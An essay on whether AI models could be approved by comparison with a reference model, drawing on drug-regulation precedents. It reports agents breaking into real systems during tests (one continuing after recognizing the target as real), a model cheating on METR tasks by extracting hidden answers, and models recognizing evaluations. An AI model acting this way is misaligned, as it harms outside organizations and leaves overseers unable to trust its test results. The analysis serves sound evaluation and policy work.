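Heavy use is especially good at exposing common, obvious faults. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in OpenAI's own tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to undo the update three days after releasing it. A model that has served the public for a year without an episode like this probably has no common, obvious fault in ordinary conversation.

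Use is much less informative about harms that also happen without the model. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The estimate can't show whether ChatGPT made them safer or put them in more danger, because nobody knows what they would have done without it. Settling a similar question about Vioxx took a trial with a placebo group. Developers could run similar trials. They already give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users to see which one people prefer, but they seldom publish what these experiments show about harm.

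A model may harm people who have never used it. For example, an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) might break into a company's server without the company noticing.

### Breaches that went undiscovered for weeks

In July 2026 Anthropic found that this had happened. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organizations in all. The earliest incident was in April, at least 12 weeks before Anthropic found it.

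In each test, Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information, and had told it that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it mistook for the fictional one, taking login credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of a database. Its written reasoning showed that it had recognized the system as real, but it continued. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

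The two organizations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the breaches. Spot checks by Anthropic would probably have missed them too. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a breach, so a person reading 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one.

OpenAI also learned late what one of its agents had done. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, it had an experimental agent research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. On June 19 the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 OpenAI emailed a public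 inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and about another month to report it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay in reporting and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

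OpenAI's account of the breach also changed. In its email, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or credentials. On September 28 it apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that by then the company counted credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It still said that the model had not accessed patients' records.

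System cards rely on tests like the ones in these cases, and both companies went for weeks without knowing what their models had done in them. The cases don't show that the versions of Claude or ChatGPT on sale are breaking into companies, because the models ran without the full safeguards of the public versions. Anthropic says that those safeguards would have blocked what Claude did, and it considers the incidents closer to a failure of the test setup than of the model.

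AI developers have one large advantage over drug companies because they can keep a full record of what a model does in tests. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look, while the trial that settled the question about Vioxx ran for about three years. With better monitoring, a developer could know more about its model's behavior in tests than any company knows about its drug's effects in patients.

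### No approved use and little reporting of harm

A drug's approval covers only the uses on its label, and Lilly had to run new trials before it could add diabetic nerve pain to duloxetine's label. A frontier model has no list of approved uses, and people use the same model to write software, check contracts and talk about a divorce. Developers prohibit some uses but don't limit the model to the uses they have tested.

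AI products can go through approval when they have a defined use. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier models, notes that FDA had approved more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024. Most of these came through 510(k), with the weaknesses of that route, but each has a stated purpose, such as flagging a possible stroke on a brain scan. A frontier developer could make a similarly narrow claim, for example about one model, in one harness, answering bank customers' questions. Evidence about that use could eventually become good enough for the model to serve as a reference, but only for later models with the same use.

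Reporting of harm is also much patchier for AI than for drugs. Drug makers must pass reports of suspected side effects on to FDA, while much of the public record on AI comes from journalists and developers' own announcements. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects such news in a public monitor. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers the Claude breaches. Readers can learn from the monitor what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often, because nobody knows how many incidents never reached the news.

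Companies that follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents to regulators. They have two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The deadline starts when the company learns of its model's involvement. In the Australian case, a rule like this could have shortened the month between discovery and notice, but not the 54 days before discovery.

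### Superseded models and withdrawn models

Duloxetine had been on the market for more than nine years when FDA approved its first generics, but an AI model remains the most capable for a much shorter time. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

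The turnover has continued. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as tied for first place in October. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi reviewed in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

A model that leads for only seven weeks can stay on the market for longer, and it doesn't become unsafe because a rival overtakes it. GPT-4 lost the lead in February 2024, but OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT until April 2025 and offered it to software developers for longer. Drugs also stay approved when better ones appear, and doctors often know the older ones best. A stored model has an advantage over a biologic as a reference because its weights don't change over time, so a developer that keeps them can run the same model again years later.

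Developers no longer want to match the models with the longest records. A generic maker in 2013 wanted a capsule that did what Cymbalta had done since 2004, but nobody building a frontier model today wants it to do only what GPT-4 did in 2023. So the natural reference is the developer's latest model, which the public may have used for only a few weeks.

Withdrawal of a reference matters more than its replacement by a newer one, because the reason for withdrawal determines whether the old evidence still counts. FDA decides whether a drug was withdrawn for safety or effectiveness reasons, but no regulator does this when an AI company retires a model. The company may have retired it because it was too expensive to run or because it had a serious fault, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's explanation.

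### Europe's rule on reference models

A voluntary European Union code published on July 10, 2025, already lets companies rely on one model when they assess another. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

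Appendix 2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter defines a "safe reference model". The definition applies to one risk at a time, so a model could be a reference for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The company must know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and the Code assumes it does if the company developed the model itself. There must be no reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable. The model must also either have reached the market before the Code was published or have completed the Code's full risk assessment.

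The company itself carries out that assessment and decides that the risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Office must have received the company's report but doesn't have to agree with it. This is a much weaker basis than FDA's finding on a reference drug.

Like medical devices that were on sale before 1976, older models can serve as references without having been assessed under the new rules. This exemption should do less damage than the one for devices did, because models from before July 2025 are much less capable than today's, and a new model generally can't score higher than its reference. The Code also seems to rule out the long chains of comparison behind some devices, because a model that skipped part of the assessment hasn't completed the full process and so can't become a reference itself.

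A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests:

- The company doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which are standard tests that are quick to run. The company may disregard a negligible margin of error, or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
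- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

The company must also leave a wide enough margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference. If the model passes, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. METR (2025) includes a section for such comparisons in a sample safety framework for developers.

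A new model passes the benchmark test no matter how far it scores below the reference. That makes sense for harms that require skill, such as helping to build a weapon, but less sense when the danger comes from how a model behaves. In Anthropic's breaches, the oldest of the three models was the one that kept attacking after it had recognized a real target. Anthropic rightly warns against reading much into three incidents, but they illustrate how a less advanced model could be less careful. The third test covers tendencies like this only if the company knows about them.

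It's unclear whether Opus 4.7 could still be a reference for cyberattacks. A critic could say that its attack on a real company gives reasonable grounds to think the risk is unacceptable. Anthropic could answer that comparisons under the Code are between single versions of models, and that the version on sale has safeguards the tested version lacked.

If a reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The appendix does not require the company to stop selling the newer model in the meantime.

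### The argument over drug-style approval

Some researchers would prefer a regulator to decide, as FDA does for drugs. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under what they call approval regulation, a company must run certain experiments and get a government license before it can sell its product. They argued that a simple version would fit frontier AI poorly in four respects.

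A regulator would find it hard to define what it was approving, because developers keep updating models, and customers fine-tune them or put them in new harnesses. Researchers running a drug trial need to know roughly what harms to look for, but a model's possible harms are hard to list, let alone assign probabilities to. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, so researchers can look for harm among the patients in a trial. A model can also harm people and organizations that don't use it, as when an agent broke into the portal of Services Australia, which was not one of its users. The developer, the companies that build products on the model and the people who use those products all influence the outcome, so it isn't obvious who should need the license.

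Carpenter and Ezell thought better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems, so they didn't reject approval altogether.

Supporters of approval reply that there is so much evidence on drugs because FDA demanded it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that FDA's requirements helped build a field of expertise, which AI lacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London made a similar case in *Safe before sale* (2023) and wanted developers to bear the burden of proving their models safe.

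*Certified Safe*, which cites Carpenter and Ezell, accepts that the obstacles are serious and treats them as problems to solve. It proposes that the largest AI projects should need approval twice, once before training and again before release. It makes ten recommendations and considers seven of them necessary to make approval workable.

The history of drug regulation partly supports this view. FDA found out which older drugs worked only after Congress told it in 1962 to check. But FDA knew what to check, which was whether each drug helped patients with a particular condition. A regulator of general-purpose models would first have to decide which of their many uses and possible harms to test, so Carpenter and Ezell's objection about unknown harms is still strong.

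The breaches of 2026 happened before release, so a license required only for selling a model would not have prevented them. OpenAI never intended its agent for the public, and Claude broke into real companies during the kind of test that an approval system would require. FDA's control over drugs starts earlier. A company must send FDA its plans before it first gives a new drug to people, and FDA has 30 days to stop the trial. The approval before training in *Certified Safe* is the nearest equivalent, but it would have helped in Anthropic's case only if the regulator had also checked that the test machines were offline.

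## Whether equivalence between AI models can be measured

Regulators can compare a generic with its reference product on just two numbers, AUC and Cmax, because laboratories can repeat both measurements and both are closely tied to the drug's effect. To show that a new AI model is equivalent to an old one, a developer would need measurements with the same properties. Researchers can already test quite reliably whether two services run the same model, but measuring whether two different models are equally safe is much harder.

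### Testing whether two services run the same model

Many companies sell access to models that someone else trained. A customer's software sends text to the company's servers through an application programming interface (API) and gets text back, so the customer can't see which model produced it. To save money, the company might store the model's weights at lower precision (quantization) or substitute a cheaper model.

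*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a statistical test for such changes. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answers vary even if nothing has changed. The test checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source.

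To do this, the auditor lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match. Let *a* be the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, *b* the average between two answers from the API, and *c* the average between one answer from each. Apart from scaling, the test statistic is

*a* + *b* − 2*c*

If both sources run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If *a* is 12, *b* is 14 and *c* is 9, the result is 8. The auditor can repeatedly compare the trusted copy with itself to see how large a result chance alone would produce.

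With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test's median chance of detecting changes such as quantization was 77.4 percent. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

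Later work made the test harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor in this method takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then checks where the API's answer ranks among the copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a version of the Gao test to agents, comparing how often two services choose each software tool.

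But honest providers also differ from one another in their randomness settings, repetition penalties and hidden instructions, and they usually don't document these choices. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore compares a service with a range of legitimate configurations instead of a single one. With that range allowed, adapted versions of the two earlier tests had no power to detect a provider that substituted another model in 10 percent of 200 requests. The company's own method detected the main substitutes between 33 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and settings, and raised false alarms on honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. When the substitute was an older release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, the method detected it 42 percent of the time with short answers and fixed settings, but never with longer answers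 and the provider's default settings.

All these tests assume that the two services are the same and look for evidence that they differ. As in the early bioequivalence studies that Schuirmann criticized, finding no difference doesn't prove equivalence, because the auditor may have collected too few answers to detect one. With enough answers, the auditor will eventually detect a difference even if it is trivial.

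That is acceptable for checking identity, which is roughly what a chemist does by confirming that a tablet contains diazepam. A developer that holds both sets of weights can compare the files instead. But a successor model is supposed to be different, so it will fail these tests, and the result won't show whether the difference matters. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the statistical difference was only moderately linked even to gaps in coding accuracy, explaining about 39 percent of their variation.

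### An equivalence test for behavior

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) comes closer to a bioequivalence study. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of harmful advice from none to all. He then asked each version questions such as whether it would take more access or resources than a task required. Another AI model classified each answer as aligned or not. For that question, declining counted as aligned.

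Each version answered every question twice, and the two sets of answers from an unchanged model differed only by chance, as they should. On the questions about access and resources, the 95 percent interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the 5 percent expected by chance. Kaplan also compared versions question by question, much as a crossover study compares each volunteer with themselves. When he found no difference, he used a 90 percent interval to work out how large a difference could remain, following the same reasoning as Schuirmann's two tests.

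A test with 30 questions in six wordings each could detect a shift of about 3 percentage points if the model nearly always gave the aligned answer, and about 6.5 to 11 points otherwise. The measurement is repeatable enough for an equivalence test of common behavior, and more questions would make it more precise.

However, the result for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, depended heavily on whether it was set to reason in writing before answering. With reasoning on, the version trained on 75 percent harmful advice gave the aligned answer 1.2 points less often than the version trained only on correct advice, with a 95 percent interval from 3.2 points less to 1.4 points more. It would have passed as equivalent with a limit of 5 points either way, the range Kaplan used as a reference. With reasoning off, the same version gave the aligned answer 30 points less often and gave harmful answers to 42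 percent of medical questions, compared with 2 percent with reasoning on.

This resembles the bupropion failure, where FDA assumed that a generic that matched the brand at 150 mg would also match it at 300 mg. A developer would have to test every setting users can choose, or at least the ones most likely to expose a difference. Kaplan's models were small and he changed them deliberately, so the gap between settings could be much smaller in a frontier model after an ordinary update.

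### Different scores under different harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

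OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol scored 7.8 percent.

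Both models can be tested in the same harness, just as ICH specifies how long volunteers fast before they take a tablet, but the choice of harness also determines which differences are visible. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 98.6 percent with maximum reasoning and 96.7 percent with none, a gap of 1.9 points. In the Standard harness, the scores were 62.7 and 35.2 percent, a gap of 27.5 points.

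If those had been two models, a developer using the Provider Adapter would have found them nearly equivalent. Both scores were close to the maximum, so the games could no longer distinguish them. Comparisons of steroid creams have the same problem if the creams stay on the skin too long.

A harness that is too weak can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so a much less able model could have scored about the same. A useful comparison needs a harness with which the reference model scores near the middle of the range. For dangerous abilities, the developer should also use the strongest harness it can build, since someone who wants to misuse the model will not limit themselves to a weak one.

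### What counts as success, and how precise the result is

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

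The time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, as it usually does. It was 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

Developers could agree on a scoring rule before the test, just as EMA asks biosimilar makers to set their limits in advance. That would stop a company from picking the rule that made its models look most alike. It wouldn't settle which rule is right, because counting cheating as failure can make a very capable model look weak. A developer would do better to report cheating separately and compare the two models on that too.

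The estimate is also imprecise under any of these rules. When METR counted cheating as failure, its 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, or about 0.44 to 3.5 times the estimate. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, or about 0.46 to 2.2 times the estimate.

Each of these ranges describes one model, whereas the limits of 0.80 to 1.25 for generics apply to a 90 percent interval for the ratio of two products. Suppose METR measured a second model on different tasks and got the same estimate and uncertainty as for Sol. If the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent interval for the ratio of the two models' results would run from about 0.29 to 3.4.

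A paired comparison on the same tasks would give a narrower interval, because a task that is unusually hard for one model is often hard for the other. If the errors in the two estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would shrink to about 0.58 to 1.74. METR would still need about six times as many tasks to fit it within the limits for generics. Long tasks are expensive to create, and METR also has to know how long people take to do them.

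Tests with many short questions are more precise. With 1,000 independent questions and a score of 80 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 2.5 points. But published margins may be too narrow. Kaplan cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

### Errors in the tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. Developers widely used it to compare models until OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent of the audited problems had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. The share could be much lower across the whole set because OpenAI audited only hard problems, but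 the flawed problems it found make up about 16 percent of the 500.

OpenAI also found that models from three companies had seen some of the problems during training. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, could quote a comment from the original programmer's fix word for word.

OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI's automated review, with a final human check, found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the full set, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped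 the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

A few broken questions are a bigger problem when a developer wants to show that two models are equivalent than when it only wants to know which is better. Both models face the same questions, so the ranking is less affected, but the gap between their scores can shrink. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken so that neither model can pass them, a 10-point gap on the other tasks becomes 7 points overall, which makes an equivalence limit easier to meet. Prior exposure to the answers can distort the comparison in either direction, depending on which model had more of it. Drug studies rarely have this second problem, because earlier studies don't change the drug.

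### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

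This shows that models can tell tests from real use when someone asks, but not that they behave differently as a result. Studies of behavior have had mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found a difference in compliance of more than 1 percent in only 5 of 25 models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added or removed a model's written remarks about being tested. In one set of open models, this had little or no effect on the answers. In other experiments, researchers altered models' internal signals instead, and this changed their behavior on safety tests, though the size and direction of the change varied between models.

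Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing the model's awareness of tests made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

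Test recognition could greatly distort a comparison even if both models take the same test. Suppose both behave perfectly whenever they recognize a test. An old model that misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks and recognizes half of all tests will misbehave in 5 percent of tests. A new model that misbehaves in 50 percent of real tasks but recognizes 90 percent of tests will also misbehave in 5 percent of tests. The two would look equivalent, although the new model misbehaves five times as often in real tasks.

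Most of the evidence suggests a smaller effect than this, but newer models are better at recognizing tests, so any error will tend to favor the successor. Sol's misbehavior was fairly obvious, and METR says it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the benchmark test in the EU's Code implies, since a new model passes that test however far it scores below its reference.

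Developers can make tests more realistic, compare the results with records of real use, and check how easily each model recognizes the tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that this awareness has several separate parts, so a low score on one measure doesn't rule out the other parts.

### How many runs a rare harm requires

The 3/*n* rule for drug trials also applies to AI models. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model does something harmful in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, a developer needs about 30,000 independent, representative runs with no failures. Even that rate could be too high for a popular product. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 80,000 failures a week.

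Comparing two models requires far more runs. Suppose both have a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs, and the developer wants to show that the new model's rate is at most 25 percent above the old one's. The developer needs about 2.5 million runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of passing, with a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing a model at the limit. Ruling out only a doubling of the rate still takes about 260,000 runs of each.

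Samples this large would be infeasible in a drug trial, but they can be affordable for AI. TokenRhythm Technologies collected nearly 144,000 short responses from small models for about $30. Long agent tasks cost far more. One run of Astra through the ARC-AGI-3 games in the Standard harness cost $26,098.

Making the runs independent and representative is harder. A developer could reach 30,000 runs by running each of 300 prompts 100 times. But if each prompt either always causes the failure or never does, the developer has effectively tested only 300 cases, and the upper bound is 1 in 100. Kaplan accounts for this by treating all the wordings of a question as one unit. The prompts must also resemble what people will ask after release, including in uses that don't exist yet.

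An average rate of harmful responses is less informative when people misuse a model deliberately. If someone finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and posts it online, thousands of people can use it the next day. By contrast, identifying the patients most likely to suffer a drug's side effects doesn't make those effects more common. When assessing misuse, developers should also compare how much effort skilled attackers need to break each model's safeguards.

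### Who could set the limit

FDA's 20 percent limit for generics was a judgment, but FDA had evidence on how dose affects patients. Lilly, for example, tested duloxetine at a range of doses, so doctors know roughly what a somewhat higher or lower dose does. There is much less evidence on how the harm an AI model causes changes with its test score. If a model scores 5 points higher on a hacking test, nobody can say with confidence how many more successful attacks will follow.

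Experts already compare models without a numerical limit. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" on models like GPT-5, partly because it saw no changes in design or training incentives critical to the risks it was considering. This may be the best anyone can do now, but two careful evaluators could disagree about what counts as incremental.

Better evidence could come from experiments like Kaplan's. He gave models different amounts of harmful training to see how a change in one measure related to a change in another, much as a biosimilar maker tests antibodies with different amounts of fucose.

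The results show why a single limit would be risky. With reasoning off, the version trained on 25 percent harmful advice gave the aligned answer on access and resources 4.7 points less often than the version trained on correct advice. With enough questions to measure it precisely, that difference would fit within a limit of 5 points. But the same version gave harmful answers to 8 percent of medical questions, compared with none for the version trained on correct advice. Each kind of harm therefore needs its own measure and limit. A dangerous ability, such as building weapons, needs only an upper limit, because a model that is worse at it is no cause for concern.

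Developers know most about their models, but they benefit from loose limits. Outside evaluators are better placed to be neutral, but they can still depend on the developer. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

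A regulator such as the EU's AI Office would be a better choice to set the limit, if it had the evidence. To get that evidence, it could require trials that randomly assign people to the old model or the new one and measure how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. It could compare those results with test scores over several generations of models to learn which differences in score matter, then set the limit before a developer tests its next model.

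## Whether similar AI models work in the same way

Even if a regulator sets a good limit on test scores, the scores cover only the prompts in the test, and users will send a popular model billions of others. Drug regulators have a similar problem when they approve a generic for patients much older or sicker than the volunteers who tested it, or a biosimilar for a disease it wasn't tested in. They rely on the third condition, that the copy works by the same mechanism as the original, so what doctors know about the original in those patients applies to the copy too.

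An AI developer needs a comparable reason to extend results from tested prompts to untested ones. Ordinary statistics would be enough if the test prompts were a random sample of everything people will ask. But people find new uses for a model after its release, and attackers look for prompts nobody has tested.

If two models have the same weights and architecture and run with the same settings, they do the same calculation for every prompt, and the argument for approval by comparison is about as strong as it is for a generic. If the weights differ, the developer has to argue either that the change was too small to matter or that both models process requests in the same way internally. How convincing either argument is depends on what changed.

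### The same weights on another service

A company that hosts someone else's model is like the maker of an ordinary generic. The weights correspond to the active ingredient, and the host's software and hardware correspond to the fillers and coating.

The comparison between a tablet's fillers and a model's host fails because fillers mostly affect how much drug reaches the blood, which one study can measure, while a host can change a model's answers in many ways, and no single measurement covers them all. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it runs OpenAI's GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own service for developers does not. Only one of the seven hosts in the paper's sample disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model.

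Even without a filter, hosting can change an answer. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it adds, a different order may give a slightly different total. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

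Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested how often batch conditions change whether a model refuses. Three small models answered the same prompts under different batch conditions, producing 31,410 scored results. Automatic scoring suggested that 0.51 percent of the safety results changed, but a manual check of 63 apparent changes confirmed only 17, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16 percent. Across 15 models, the automatic rate ranged from zero to 2.39 percent, and more of the changes were toward refusal than away from it.

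Batching seems to be the cause in this case. Kadadekar reran 55 of the apparent changes, and 22 recurred with the standard software. None occurred with a setting that makes the calculation independent of the batch. These were test servers, so commercial hosts could show larger differences, but batching alone gives little reason to repeat a full safety assessment.

It matters more whether the host is really running the same weights. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined three unofficial resellers that claim to offer models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Scores for harmful answers ranged from about 0.23 points below the official service's scores to nearly double them. They also checked the identity of 24 model services the resellers sold, and 11 failed. *DiFR* also found that hosts of an open Llama model differed widely in how closely they matched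 the original, though harmless differences in settings could explain some of this.

### Compressed weights

In a typical 4-bit quantized copy of a model, each weight takes one of only sixteen values within its group, and the file is about a quarter of its original size. Like a manufacturing change to a biologic, quantization leaves many small differences between the old and new versions. The company that quantizes its model knows exactly what it changed, as an original drug maker does. But a biologic's maker can also rank quality attributes by how much they matter to patients, and nobody can yet rank a model's billions of weights in this way.

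Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. One test used 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of them and its 4-bit copy with 34.8 percent, a drop of 10.3 points with a 95 percent interval from 6.2 to 14.0. The other two models showed no significant change. The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm.

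A second test forced each reply to begin with a few words of compliance. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B then gave harmful content 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. When people labeled a sample of the replies, the estimated increase was larger but less precise. The 4-bit Llama, which had become more cautious on the jailbreaks, did not change on this test.

Kaya then asked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. If *w* stands for the original weights and *e* for the rounding errors, the 4-bit copy has weights *w* + *e*. Kaya built other versions with weights

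*w* + *c* × *e*

and varied *c* from −1, which reverses every error, to 2, which doubles it. Behavior changed roughly in proportion to *c*. At *c* = 0.5, Llama complied with 5.8 percent fewer of the jailbreaks in absolute terms, a little over half the full drop. When Kaya shuffled the errors among the weights, the shifts went in both directions and averaged close to zero.

This partly supports approval by comparison, because small changes of the same kind had small effects. But the total size of the errors couldn't be used to predict whether a model would become more or less willing to comply. A different 4-bit format, with slightly more bits per weight, changed neither Llama nor Qwen2.5.

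Ordinary quality tests can miss a loss of safety when a model is compressed. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and compression format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten combinations, answer quality held up or improved while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, whose quality score rose. AI models did all the scoring, but using a second model changed none of the nine clearest cases, and the overall result doesn't depend on borderline ones.

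### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to change its behavior. The closest equivalent for drugs is chemically modifying an approved drug. For instance, attaching a long polymer to filgrastim produces pegfilgrastim, which stays in the body much longer. FDA approved pegfilgrastim in 2002 after separate trials. A chemist can say where the polymer is attached and what it is for, but fine-tuning can alter weights throughout a model, including ones that also affect behavior the developer wanted to keep.

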